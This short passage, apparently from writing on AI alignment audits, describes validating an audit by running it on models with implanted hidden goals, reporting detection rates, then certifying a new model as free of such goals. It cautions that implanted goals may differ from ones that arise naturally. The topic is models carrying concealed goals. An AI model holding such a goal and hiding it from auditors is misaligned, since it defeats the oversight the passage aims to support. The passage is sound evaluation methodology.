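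An auditor can support a narrower certificate by first running the whole audit on models with implanted goals. In the certificate, the auditor would state what kinds of goal the audit found, how often it found them, and how those models were trained and prompted. The auditor could then add that the same audit found no such goal in the new model. Readers would still have to judge how closely the implanted goals resemble one that might arise on its own.
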